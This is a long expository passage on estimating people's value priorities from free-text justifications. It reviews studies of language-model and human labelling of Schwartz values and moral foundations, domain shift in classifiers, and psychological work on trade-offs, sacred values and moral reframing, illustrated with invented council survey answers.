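To compare inferred values with questionnaire answers, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the World Values Survey answers of 20 people and had it write about 20 social topics as each person. They then inferred the values from those texts, and the results matched the questionnaires 78% of the time. But because GPT-4 had seen the answers, its texts probably expressed the values more plainly and consistently than the real people would have.

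### Which values models confuse

Wrong labels are less harmful if they are random, because they roughly cancel out over many texts. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) show that language models' errors are not random. They gave 21 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and excluded one model that often failed to return a usable answer. Each model had to name the main value in each text, plus two alternatives. The prompt named the ten values without defining them.

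On average, the models chose the expected value for 68.3% of the texts and included it in their top three for 89.2%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, chose the expected value for 85.9%. In about half of the errors, the model chose a neighbour of the expected value on Schwartz's circle, where similar values are next to each other. That is twice the share that Chetvergov and colleagues would expect from how often each model uses each label.

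Many of the confusions went mainly one way:

| Expected value | Label given instead | How often | How often in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Chetvergov and colleagues read the texts that at least half of the models got wrong in the same way. They found that models had often labelled concern for everyone as care for particular people. If a resident wrote that everybody should be able to afford clean energy, a model might label this as care for the neighbours. Models also confused following a rule with the safety the rule brings.

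The size of these errors varied greatly between models. One labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. A council that switched models between two surveys could therefore see an apparent change in its residents' values that was caused only by the switch.

The expected values in this study came from other models. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which two language models had agreed, about a third of those that both had labelled, so the texts were probably clearer than most. Two people then labelled each text independently. At least one chose the expected value for 95% of the texts, but both did for only 61%. The 20 models did only slightly better on the texts that both people had confirmed (70.6%), so ambiguous texts explain few of their errors.

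### How far human readers agree

The two people who labelled each Russian text chose the same value 62.4% of the time. They had definitions and examples, the texts were fairly clear, and they had to pick exactly one value. Agreement is usually lower when the task is closer to real use.

In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) had five computer science students label 50 justifications from the Dutch energy survey, using 20 categories based on Schwartz's values. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.0144, barely above the 0 expected by chance and far below the 1 of perfect agreement. They agreed much more on the topic of each text (0.514). The students were told to follow their own perspective and could choose any number of values, which may partly explain their low agreement on values. Schwartz's list is also a poor fit for energy policy, as we saw with thrift.

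A larger study of social media posts had similar results. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts from X expressed each of 19 values. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for others in it, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. The average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.201. Epstein and colleagues warn that this measure can understate agreement, since two people who each see a single, different value in a post get a score slightly below zero even though they agree that the other 17 are absent.

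Some of this disagreement comes from the readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly readers held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A council officer who cares a lot about security may therefore see it more often in residents' answers than a colleague would.

### Why disagreement limits accuracy

If 60% of readers think a justification expresses self-direction and 40% think it expresses security, even the best system that gives one answer will match a randomly chosen reader only 60% of the time. It does so by choosing self-direction.

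We can estimate how often the best possible system would match one reader of the Russian texts. For a given text, let *p*₁, *p*₂, … be the shares of readers who would choose each value, and let *p*max be the largest share. Two random readers agree with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, while the best single answer matches a random reader with probability *p*max. The sum of squares is between *p*max² and *p*max. So if two readers agree 62.4% of the time on average, the best possible system would match one reader between 62.4% and 79% of the time (0.79 is the square root of 0.624). The labels that Chetvergov and colleagues used as the expected answers matched individual readers 78.1% of the time, close to the top of that range.

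This assumes that the system has no information about the reader, but Epstein and colleagues show that such information can help. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with individual people's at 0.165, less than two people's ratings did with each other. After further training on posts that people had largely agreed about, the correlation rose to 0.294. This is higher than the correlation between two people because the trained model predicts something like the average opinion, which is usually closer to any one person's view than another person's is. Adding information about each person, in the form of their answers to 25 extra questions, raised the correlation to 0.334.

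Dobrinoiu and colleagues tried to predict individual students' value labels from how each student had marked the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of the texts. Without these marks, a small Llama model had an average F1-score of 0.217. With all four kinds of mark for the text in question and nine similar ones, the average rose to about 0.35, and the score for the student most familiar with values was 0.444. No single kind of mark improved the score consistently. The method demands a lot of readers, who must mark each new text in four ways before the system can predict its value label. The results are only a first indication, because the study covered five students and 50 texts.

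Predicting what a particular reader will see in a text is useful for a social media feed, which serves the reader, but value preference estimation is about what the writer values. Five officials could agree that our household wanted lower bills and all be wrong. High agreement between readers makes a label more credible but doesn't prove it correct. The simplest further check is to ask the writer whether the label is right.

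### Why a label is not yet a rank

A correct label shows that a value is present in a justification, but not how the writer ranks it against other values. "It's greener, and cheaper too" and "It's cheaper, and greener too" differ in emphasis, but both would get labels for nature and cost, which leaves the two values tied.

Counting labels over many texts may break the tie, but the counts will include the model's errors. Suppose someone writes ten texts that express universalism and four that express benevolence. At the average error rates Chetvergov and colleagues found, the models would label about five of the 14 texts as universalism and about six as benevolence, reversing the order of the two values. Even with perfect labels, the counts would depend on the topic. A survey about wind turbines will produce many mentions of the landscape from people who rarely think about it otherwise.

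Generative Psychometrics for Values scores a person on each value by averaging over the statements where that value comes up. Someone who supports tradition once, in passing, can therefore score as high on it as someone who defends it in every post. The score measures how consistently a person supports a value rather than how much it matters to them compared with other values.

Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) tested identification and ranking separately in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, read transcripts of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes and worries, and each picked out the values that stood out most. Their majority view gave a top three for each interview. The experts agreed only moderately (0.389 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Four open language models then ranked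 the values in the same transcripts.

Qwen3, the best of the four models, was almost as good as an individual expert at finding the top three values, with an F1-score of 0.57 against 0.58. On a measure that also counts the order of the values, it scored 0.37 and the experts 0.52. All four models named security much more often than the experts did. Combining the rankings of three models improved both scores by roughly 0.1, though it can't be expected to remove an error that all the models share. Twelve interviews are too few for precise figures, and results varied widely between interviews for both experts and models.

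## How does context change the words for a value?

Suppose the council that asked the solar street's residents about panels later asks them about heat pumps. The householder who was "tired of the energy company deciding what we pay" now writes, "Nobody is going to make me rip out a boiler that works." Both answers express self-determination, but they share no words. A classifier trained on the answers about panels could easily miss the value in the second.

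A *domain* is the subject or setting that a set of texts comes from, such as one policy survey or one protest movement. Moving from one domain to another can have three effects:

- People express the same value in other words. In driving, safety is about speed limits and seat belts, while in the Covid-19 pandemic it was about face masks and social distancing.
- The same word points to another value. "Taxes" may suggest authority in a libertarian blog and community in a socialist one.
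- People's priorities really change, as when a pandemic leads someone to put safety above freedom.

The first two examples come from *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022). Both concern language, and only the third example concerns what people value. All three effects can change a classifier's counts in the same way.

### Comparing two domains word by word

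In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) present Tomea, a method for finding which words a classifier relies on in each domain. They tested it on 35,108 English tweets from seven domains: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the MeToo movement, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, and a collection of hate speech. Annotators had labelled the tweets as nonmoral or by moral element. The ten elements are the virtue and vice of each moral foundation, such as loyalty and betrayal.

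The first step is to train one classifier for each of the seven domains. Each is trained on the other six domains before its own. A council with some old labelled surveys and one new one would probably train its classifier in the same order, but the shared training may make the classifiers look more alike than the domains are.

The second step is to score each word with *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among the words that produced it. The program removes words in every combination and measures how much the probability of a label rises when it restores a given word. Suppose a resident writes only "own power". A classifier gives self-determination a probability of 0.10 with neither word present, 0.30 with "own" alone, 0.20 with "power" alone and 0.80 with both. "Own" adds 0.20 alone and 0.60 when "power" is present, so its score is the average, 0.40. "Power" adds 0.10 alone and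 0.50 when "own" is present, so its score is 0.30. The two scores add up to 0.70, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

Tomea then adds up each word's scores over all the tweets in the domain and merges forms of the same word. It converts each total to the number of standard deviations above or below the average total. This produces a word list for each moral element in each domain.

The last step measures how far apart two domains are. For one moral element, take the *n* words that appear in both lists, and let *a*₁ … *a*ₙ be their scores in the first domain and *b*₁ … *b*ₙ their scores in the second. The distance for that element is

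*m* = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ)²) / *n*

and the overall distance between the two domains combines all ten elements:

*d* = √(*m*₁² + *m*₂² + … + *m*₁₀²)

Dividing by *n* is meant to give a lower *m* to domains that share more words. If every shared word differed by 1, *m* would be 0.1 with 100 shared words but only 0.01 with 10,000. Words that appear in only one domain don't count, so "boiler" could not help separate a survey about heat pumps from one where the word never appears.

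The overall distances between domains, multiplied by 100, ranged from 4.62 to 6.84. Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter were close, at 4.64, as Liscio and colleagues had expected. But the election and Hurricane Sandy were just as close, at 4.62, and it is hard to see why people would talk about morality so similarly in those two domains.

### Do the distances mean anything?

If two domains use similar words for values, a classifier trained on one should do well on the other. Liscio and colleagues tested each classifier on the six other domains and found a correlation of −0.79 between F1-score and the distance between domains, so classifiers tended to do better on closer domains.

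The pattern failed for the classifiers from the Baltimore and hate speech domains, where the correlations were 0.43 and 0.31. Few tweets in those domains express any value. The hate speech collection has 4,509 tweets labelled nonmoral and four labelled fairness, so a classifier can't learn much about fairness from it. Sparse labels make the word lists unreliable, which increases the distances, and they also lower the F1-scores. These two domains therefore seem to account for much of the overall result. Among the other five domains, the correlation between the published distances and scores is only about −0.3. A council could use a large distance as a warning that an old classifier may not suit a new survey, but a small distance wouldn't be much reassurance that it does.

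Liscio and colleagues also compared the distances with human judgment. They showed 159 crowdworkers the ten highest-scoring words for one moral element in three domains, and asked which of two domains was more like the third. The answers correlated with Tomea's distances at 0.4 on average, ranging from 0.74 for fairness and 0.63 for betrayal to 0.20 for authority and −0.05 for purity. A low correlation may mean that the domains hardly differ on that element, or that the differences are hard to see. The workers also saw only ten words per domain, whereas the distances used every shared word.

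The individual words are easier to interpret:

| Word | Moral element | Score in one domain | Score in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality | fairness | 21.9 (All Lives Matter) | 27.7 (Black Lives Matter) |
| treason | betrayal | 2.6 (All Lives Matter) | 24.6 (Black Lives Matter) |
| brotherhood | purity | 26.9 (All Lives Matter) | 8.3 (Black Lives Matter) |
| embarrassing | degradation | −0.1 (Hurricane Sandy) | 27.2 (Baltimore protests) |

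In Tomea, "equality" scores highly for fairness in both movements, while "treason" scores highly for betrayal in only one. Tomea adds up scores over all tweets, so a word can score highly just because it is common. "Treason" might be an equally strong sign of betrayal in both movements but appear more often in one.

There are also signs of the second effect. "Looting" pointed to harm in the All Lives Matter tweets (3.5) and to cheating in the election tweets (6.4).

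Subversion is the most troubling example for value preference estimation. Its high-scoring words included "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets, and "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter tweets. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the first set of tweets condemns subversion and the second encourages it, though they say their examples might change with more data. Four words are thin evidence, but if they are right, counting "subversion" labels would put people who fear disorder in the same group as people who call for it.

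### What a classifier keeps and what it forgets

Labelling thousands of texts for every new survey is expensive, so it matters how much a classifier can carry over from old ones. The 2022 study by Liscio and colleagues tested this on the same seven sets of tweets. They treated six sets as old data and the seventh as a new domain, trained a classifier in four different ways, and repeated this with each set as the new one. These are the average F1-scores, with every label counting equally:

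| Training | Score on the new domain | Score on the six old domains |
|---|---|---|
| Old domains only | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| New domain only | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Old domains, then the new one | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| All seven together | 0.53 | 0.66 |

A classifier trained on six other domains did almost as well on a new domain as one trained only on that domain. So some of what it learned about values carried over, at least when the training domains were varied. Training on the old domains first and then on the new one worked better than either alone, mostly because it helped with rare values. With only 10% of the new domain's tweets, or about 500, this approach matched a classifier trained only on 90% of them.

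But retraining made the classifier worse at the old domains, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Its average score there fell from 0.66 to 0.55, and to 0.42 when the new domain was hate speech, where few tweets express a value. After retraining, a larger share of its mistakes on the old domains came from labelling a tweet nonmoral when it expressed a value.

This could mislead a council that retrains its classifier on the heat pump survey and then runs it again on the old solar survey. The retrained classifier would detect fewer values than before in the same answers. Training on all the surveys together avoids this, if the council has kept the old texts and labels. If it hasn't, it should use the old classifier for the old survey.

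In each setting of the study, more than half of the classifier's counted errors matched the label that at least one human annotator had chosen, so some of these errors were not clear mistakes.

### Large language models in other domains and languages

Prompting a large language model doesn't retrain it, so the model keeps what it has already learned. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) prompted three models to label the moral foundations in tweets, Reddit comments and news articles. Average accuracy was 82% on tweets, 84% on Reddit comments and 82% on news. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on texts with and without the value. The source of the text seems to have made little difference.

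A trained classifier is less accurate on text from a different platform. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) tested classifiers on tweets. Those trained on tweets had F1-scores of 0.78 for fairness and 0.74 for authority, while one trained on Reddit comments scored 0.63 and 0.60. Claude Sonnet 4, which had no special training, scored 0.67 for fairness, slightly better than the Reddit-trained classifier, and 0.49 for authority, which was clearly worse.

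The same two researchers published these papers a month apart and came to opposite conclusions about language models. On the same collection of tweets, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 58% of those about authority in the first paper and 15% in the second. A major reason is that the researchers changed the definition of a correct label. The first paper counted a value as present if any annotator had marked it, while the second weighted each annotator's labels by their estimated reliability. Anyone testing whether a model works in a new domain therefore has to decide first which annotators to trust.

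By the second paper's standard, the models missed 19% of the values and the average annotator missed 53%, though the models also gave more false labels (16% versus 10%). In one Reddit comment about a therapist who betrayed a confidence, Claude marked all five foundations and no annotator marked any. Skorski and Landowska think the annotators overlooked the values, and an independent expert sided with the models in most of the similar cases checked. But when a comment gets every label, the labels don't show which value its writer puts first.

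Changing the language is a harder test. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, had Claude translate about 50,000 of these tweets and Reddit comments into Polish, then trained the same kind of classifier on each version. Skórski measured how often each classifier gave a higher score to a random post that expresses a value than to a random post that doesn't. This rate was usually only one or two percentage points lower for the Polish classifiers. The gap was largest for authority, which Skórski attributes to differences in how Poles express it.

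That explanation seems doubtful, because the posts were translated from English and kept the labels given to the English originals. The study shows that translation preserves the cues a classifier uses, but it can't show whether Poles would use the same expressions to defend authority or see authority in the same posts. Skórski acknowledges that native speakers would have to relabel the texts to find out.

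Asking a model to judge Polish texts directly may not give it a Polish reader's understanding either. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *One Model, Many Morals* that the moral judgments of 13 open models changed considerably with the language, but the moral concepts behind those judgments did not adapt to the local culture to the same extent. However, they studied the models' own judgments, and labelling someone else's values is a different task.

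### When the priorities themselves change

*Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* (2021) provides some direct evidence for the third effect. It compared how the same people rated values in general and in the setting of health apps. Some people ordered the values differently in the two settings, and others chose completely different values. The study was preliminary, and it used a different instrument for each setting, so the wording of the questions may explain part of the change.

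In free text, a real change is very easy to confuse with a change in wording. Suppose 1,000 residents answer the solar survey and self-determination is a reason for 400 of them. The classifier finds it in half of those 400 answers and wrongly adds it to 10% of the other 600, which makes 260 labels. In the heat pump survey it assigns 380. Any of the three effects could produce exactly that number:

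| What changed | Residents with the value | Share the classifier finds | False labels among the rest | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar survey, for comparison | 400 | 50% | 10% | 260 |
| Residents use words the classifier knows better | 400 | 80% | 10% | 380 |
| A familiar word now has another meaning | 400 | 50% | 30% | 380 |
| The value matters to more residents | 700 | 50% | 10% | 380 |

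In the third row, residents might be asking for "independent advice" about heat pumps, which has more to do with trust than with self-determination. The council would see labels rise by almost half in every case, and the obvious conclusion would be that residents now care more about deciding for themselves.

The total alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but reading a random sample of answers from each survey can help. If people read 200 answers from each, they can estimate how often the classifier misses the value and how often it labels an answer with the value when it's absent, then correct the totals. The sample needs to include some answers that received no label, since the missed cases are among them. The correction is only as accurate as the readers' judgments, and readers often disagree about values.

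Even correct counts partly reflect the topic. A method from *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) gets closer to priorities by modelling decisions. It was designed to find out why a language model judges moral dilemmas more harshly in one language than in another. Let *P* be the probability of one of the two verdicts, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be how strongly each moral foundation features in a dilemma. Then

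log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

If only *β*₀ changes with the language, the model has become harsher or more lenient overall. If the order of the other weights changes, its priorities have changed. A council could fit the same formula to residents' decisions, with *P* as the chance that they support a proposal and each *x* as how well it serves a value. But to compare two surveys, the council would need equally accurate scores for each *x* in both. If the scores are noisier in one survey, the weights from that survey will usually shrink towards zero, and a value may appear to matter less only because the council measured it less accurately.

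### Lists made for one context

Another response is to use a different list of values for each subject. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method in which a small group of annotators builds the list in two stages from what people write about the subject.

In the first, each annotator works alone, reading opinions and writing down the values behind them, with keywords for each value. There may be far too many opinions to read, so a program next shows the opinion least similar to those the group has already seen and to the values that annotator has recorded. The annotator stops when new opinions no longer change the list.

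In the second stage, the group combines its lists. The program shows the two most similar values, and the annotators merge them, reword them or leave them unchanged, then move on to the next pair. At the end they write a *defining goal* for each value, explaining what holding that value means in this context.

Two groups of three annotators used the method on 59,461 opinions about relaxing Covid-19 measures and 3,221 about energy policy from the Dutch municipality's survey. The groups' lists of values differed, but every value in one overlapped with at least one in the other. For energy, one group had "planning for rainy days" and the other had "technical reliability", and both were about preparing for the unexpected.

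These lists help with the first two effects because readers can use the keywords and goals to recognize a value in that setting. One Covid respondent wrote that "loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona". A reader using a general list might link "killer" to security. The Covid lists include mental health, and one has "loneliness" as a keyword for it.

In the extended study, Liscio and colleagues had crowdworkers label 100 opinions on each subject with these lists and with Schwartz's ten values. The workers identified more values with the specific lists and agreed more about them, though agreement was still low overall. They also found the energy values less clear than Schwartz's when they saw only the descriptions. "Distrust", defined as not wanting governments or large companies to solve citizens' problems for them, was the least clear.

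Rankings from different lists aren't directly comparable, so specific lists don't solve the problem of detecting a real change in priorities. One energy list has "energy independence", while both Covid lists have "autonomy". Schwartz's list would also miss some changes, because several energy values overlapped with his value of self-direction. If a resident went from wanting independence from the energy company to wanting a say in local plans, the count of self-direction labels might not change.

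## What does the wording reveal about a trade-off?

Even a classifier that has learned how people talk about a subject produces only labels. Labels leave out words such as "although" and "as long as", which are often the only words in a justification that connect one value to another.

Suppose a council asks residents whether to allow wind turbines near their village. Five of them vote yes and give these (invented) reasons:

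| Resident | Justification | Most natural reading | Evidence for that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | "We need clean energy." | Clean energy is a reason for her vote | Tested, with mixed accuracy |
| Bram | "We need clean energy, although it spoils the view." | Clean energy outweighed the view this time | Plausible; related studies disagree |
| Carla | "Fine by me, as long as residents decide where they go." | Without a local say, she would vote no | Plausible |
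| Dirk | "You cannot put a price on a liveable climate." | No sum of money would outweigh the climate | Tested; refusals are often less absolute than they sound |
| Els | "The whole village can accept it, because the profits stay here." | She wants agreement, or the money, or both | Plausible, but risky |

### Naming one value

We can't rank Anna's values from her answer, because it mentions only one. She may care about clean energy more than anything else, or it may be the only one of her values that the turbines affect.

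If she had written "We desperately need clean energy", the emphasis might seem to help. *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text* (de la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski, 2026) describes a system that grades this kind of emphasis. One language model finds the values in a text, and another grades the text's stance on each, from strong support through neutral to strong resistance. A separate grade, *reframing*, covers texts that accept a value but change its meaning, as when a resident writes that real independence means making our own power and not blocking other people's.

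Their worked example is a text by someone who used to want to climb the corporate ladder but now thinks personal fulfilment "matters more than" titles or paychecks. The system graded self-direction as strongly supported and achievement as mildly resisted. That order is right, but the writer had already stated it. Anna makes no such comparison, so a grade would only measure how emphatic she is, and some people are emphatic about everything. Correcting for that, as Schwartz does with questionnaire scores, would require more than one sentence from each writer.

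So far, de la Cruz and colleagues have tested only the first step, finding the values. On 7,600 short texts, their best model found 45% of the values that annotators marked, and only 27.5% of its labels were correct. They leave checking the grades against human judgment to future work.

It is easier to test whether a text supports or opposes a value. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to decide whether a text agrees with a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Its F1-score was 0.97 on a test set built around value statements, but only 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets about political topics. The statement can be any sentence, so a council could enter a comparison such as "Clean energy matters more than the view". For Anna's text, the right answer would be "neither". But Friedman and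 colleagues don't give a separate score for comparisons, and they warn against attributing the values their system finds to the person who wrote the text.

### Conceding a cost

Bram counts the view as a real loss and votes for the turbines anyway. It is tempting to conclude that he ranks clean energy above the landscape, but that doesn't follow. His vote also depends on how much the turbines would do for each value. If he simply weighs one against the other, he votes yes when

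*w*(energy) × gain in clean energy > *w*(view) × damage to the view

where each *w* is the weight he gives that value. Suppose the gain is 8 on a ten-point scale and the damage is 3. If Bram gives clean energy a weight of 0.3 and the view 0.7, the two sides come to 2.4 and 2.1, so he votes yes even though he cares more than twice as much about the view. All we learn is that he doesn't weigh the view more than 8/3, or about 2.7, times as heavily as clean energy. Anna's vote sets the same limit for her if she has the same two values in mind. Bram's "although" adds that the view was one of his considerations.

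A grade for intensity could easily misrepresent a trade-off like this. De la Cruz and colleagues define mild resistance to include playing a value down, and their system gave that grade to achievement when fulfilment had become more important. By the same logic, it might grade Bram as resisting the protection of the landscape, when he has only ranked it below something else.

*Integrative complexity*, a measure from psychology, looks more promising for concessions. It is the degree to which a text recognises different considerations and connects them. *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) describes how trained readers usually score it from 1 to 7. *Differentiation* means recognising more than one dimension of a subject or more than one point of view. *Integration* means relating them to each other, for example by discussing a trade-off. Anna's answer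 would score 1 because it does neither. Bram's shows some differentiation, and would show integration if he added, "We can take the turbines down in 25 years, but we can't undo the warming, so I'd accept a worse view for now."

The score measures how the reasoning is structured, regardless of its conclusion. A neighbour who voted no, "although we need clean energy", would get about the same score as Bram. So complexity can't show which value mattered more to someone, but it might show how close the two were in importance. Tetlock's *value pluralism model* predicts that people reason in more complex ways when an issue creates a conflict between two values they hold strongly and about equally.

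The evidence is mixed on whether complex reasoning shows that someone ranks two conflicting values closely. Koo and Min (2001), in *Integrative Complexity of Reasoning*, asked people about policy issues that brought pairs of values into conflict. They could predict the complexity of people's reasoning from how closely they ranked the two values and how highly they ranked them on average. Once these were taken into account, being liberal or conservative made little difference. But Myyry (2002), in *Everyday value conflicts and integrative complexity of thought*, studied 126 university students and found no support for this model. Those who reasoned in more complex ways cared more about values concerned with more than oneself, such as the welfare of others, while those who reasoned more simply cared more about values such as power and achievement. A complex answer may therefore be better evidence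 of what kind of values someone holds than of how closely they rank two of them.

Complexity also depends on the circumstances in which people write or speak. Suedfeld and colleagues report higher scores when people have had time to think, and lower scores in speech and under time pressure. Koo and Min found that people reasoned in more complex ways in roles with high accountability. A council will probably get simpler answers from a comment box at the end of a long survey than from the same residents at a public hearing.

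Scoring by hand is slow, since readers may need up to two weeks of training. A program called AutoIC scores text automatically by looking for more than 3,500 words and phrases that tend to signal complexity. "On the other hand" adds two points to the starting score of 1, but no text can score above 3 without words that signal integration. In its original tests, AutoIC's scores correlated with those of expert readers at 0.82 for whole documents but only 0.46 for single paragraphs, and later tests on paragraphs gave similar results. Bram's justification is one sentence long, so a program like this would not score it reliably.

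### Setting a condition

Taken literally, Carla's answer reveals something her vote doesn't: she would rather have no turbines than turbines on sites someone else picks, though nobody offered her that choice. Losing the local say would matter more to her than whatever she likes about the project, which we don't know because she names no value in its favour. A classifier would add a label for landscape to Bram's answer and one for self-determination to Carla's, but the labels wouldn't show that he accepts the loss he mentions and she wouldn't accept hers.

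For *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) showed 50 people actions that many would condemn, such as felling an old-growth forest, and listed circumstances that might make each one acceptable. Respondents accepted saving a human life as a justification in 30% of cases, preventing a global problem in 23% and economic benefits in 11%. The conditions they accepted give a rough order of the group's values, though the percentages also depend on how large a benefit people imagined.

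But those respondents chose from a list, while Carla wrote down the one condition that occurred to her. She may have others, and she may be presenting a preference as a requirement in the hope that the council will give residents a say. The way to find out is to ask her whether she would still vote yes if the province picked the sites.

### Refusing the trade-off

Dirk objects to comparing the climate with money at all, which goes further than ranking the climate higher. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a value *sacred* when a community treats it as so important that nobody may weigh it against ordinary goods. Weighing it against money is a *taboo trade-off*. They trace the objection to what such a comparison would mean for the person making it ("To compare is to destroy"), since someone who puts a price on a friendship has already stopped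 acting as a friend.

In one experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, 228 people read about a hospital director who had to choose either between saving a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant and saving the hospital money, or between two sick children. Tetlock calls the second choice a *tragic trade-off* because both sides are sacred. Across two experiments, putting a price on sacred values led to moral outrage and to *moral cleansing*, in which people reaffirm the values under threat. Tetlock and colleagues also predict that the longer a decision maker considers such a trade, the angrier observers will be, even if the decision maker finally protects the sacred value.

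Dirk may therefore be using his sentence to show where he stands as well as to report how he weighs things. Tetlock and colleagues describe a community's declarations about a sacred value as expressed preferences, and note that people's actual choices may contradict them. Dirk's sentence also doesn't show how he ranks the climate against the landscape, which he may hold sacred too.

Baron and Leshner tested how absolute such refusals are. They read 13 situations to 50 students and asked whether the action in each was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Students said yes 57% of the time. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would make the action acceptable. Students could do this for about half of their refusals, but changed their answer for only about 10%. In later experiments, people were less likely to refuse when the harm was small or improbable.

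Baron and Leshner conclude that these values are open to challenge, but most of the refusals did not change when challenged. People seem quite attached to the word "never" even when they can think of exceptions. Perhaps "never" often means "not for anything you are likely to offer me". Baron and Spranca suggest another explanation in *Protected Values* (1997), that people's absolute rules apply to actions rather than consequences. Someone with a rule against selling off nature may find a small sale as wrong as a large one.

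Refusals also depend on how someone describes the trade-off. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when it is presented as a routine or tragic one. Dirk might reject "Is the climate worth €2 million?" but answer "Should the council spend its €2 million on turbines or on insulating the school?" without complaint.

Taken literally, Dirk's refusal gives the climate infinite weight against money, which matters for any method that gives values numerical weights. Baron and Leshner point out that if even one person puts an infinite price on something, the average price is infinite too. It seems safer to record that Dirk puts the climate above money at the stakes under discussion, and then ask him about a practical choice.

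### Appealing to what others will accept

Els gives a reason that she expects the village to share. She may value agreement among residents, which would count as cooperation on the Dutch municipality's list. She may want the profits herself. Or she may want clean energy and think that money is the argument most likely to persuade her neighbours. The system by Friedman and colleagues records whether the author of a text or someone else holds each judgment it extracts. That is a sensible precaution, but even a careful human reader couldn't tell who holds the judgment Els expresses here.

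Choosing an argument to suit the audience's values is called *moral reframing*. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer showed pro-environmental messages to American liberals and conservatives. A message about pollution contaminating nature and people's bodies, which appeals to the moral foundation of purity, largely closed the gap between the two groups by raising conservatives' support. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), they found that conservatives were more open to universal health care, and liberals to military spending, when the argument appealed to their own side's values.

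Feinberg and Willer's 2015 experiments suggest that people rarely appeal to their audience's values. If they always did, a justification would be better evidence of what the audience values than of what the writer does. The experiments asked liberals to write arguments that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and asked conservatives to persuade liberals to make English the official language of the United States. Most people appealed to their own side's values, and very few used the other side's. So most residents probably argue from their own values, at least when nobody has coached them.

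That assumption is weaker for a campaign group, which may have tested several messages and chosen the one that worked best. Its supporters may repeat the message in their own survey answers. If 40 residents write that turbines will "keep our air pure", they may all care about purity or have all read the same leaflet. The council can check for repeated phrases, though a resident who borrows a phrase may still agree with it.

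To decide how much to discount such an answer, a reader needs a speaker model that includes whom the writer is trying to convince.

### Frequency, order and silence

Even in ordinary sentences, people don't always mention their most important values first or most often, and they sometimes mention values they don't care about. This makes it much harder to rank their values from what they say.

Some methods rank a person's values by counting how often they mention each one. Suppose Bram had written, "I'll miss the view from the church, and the view from the dyke, and my mother will miss the view from her kitchen. But we need the energy." He mentions the view three times and energy once, yet he voted for the turbines. People often write more about the value they decided against because they feel they should explain why. Counts over many texts may be more reliable, provided the topics vary.

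The order of the reasons is no more reliable as a sign of which one matters more to the writer, because some writers begin with their main reason and others build up to it. For example, "We need clean energy, although it spoils the view" and "It spoils the view, but we need clean energy" make the same concession in opposite orders.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) ranked values by the order in which they appeared in arguments, but they studied language models rather than people. They asked five families of small models to respond to 1,360 everyday dilemmas with 5, 10 or 20 arguments, and told them to put their preferred values first. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument. If privacy first came up in the second of ten arguments in one answer and the fifth of ten in another, its positions were 0.2 and 0.5, averaging 0.35. Values with lower averages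 ranked higher.

Nair and Wang also had the models choose between the two actions in each dilemma, and estimated a second set of preferences from the values the chosen actions served. The two sets were only weakly correlated. Preferences also shifted with the number of arguments, and training the models to follow human preferences improved consistency only modestly. So order was a poor guide to choices, even though the models had been told to make it meaningful. People might do better, since small models may be bad at following such an instruction. But survey respondents don't normally receive one, so there is even less reason to expect their order to match their priorities.

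The same study also gives slight evidence against counting words. Models tended to give more elaborate arguments for the values they preferred less. When Nair and Wang read some of one model's answers, they found that it sometimes added counterarguments in favour of the values it preferred. In those cases, a longer passage about a value suggested that the model ranked it lower. Nair and Wang did not test whether people write this way, but Bram's three mentions of the view show how they might.

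Silence is the hardest of the three to interpret. Anna doesn't mention the view, perhaps because she finds it unimportant or too obvious to mention, because her house faces the other way, or because she had only a minute to write. Silence about money may have another explanation. If Tetlock's theory is right, people feel tainted by merely considering a taboo trade-off, so a resident who weighed the subsidy against the landscape has a reason not to mention it.

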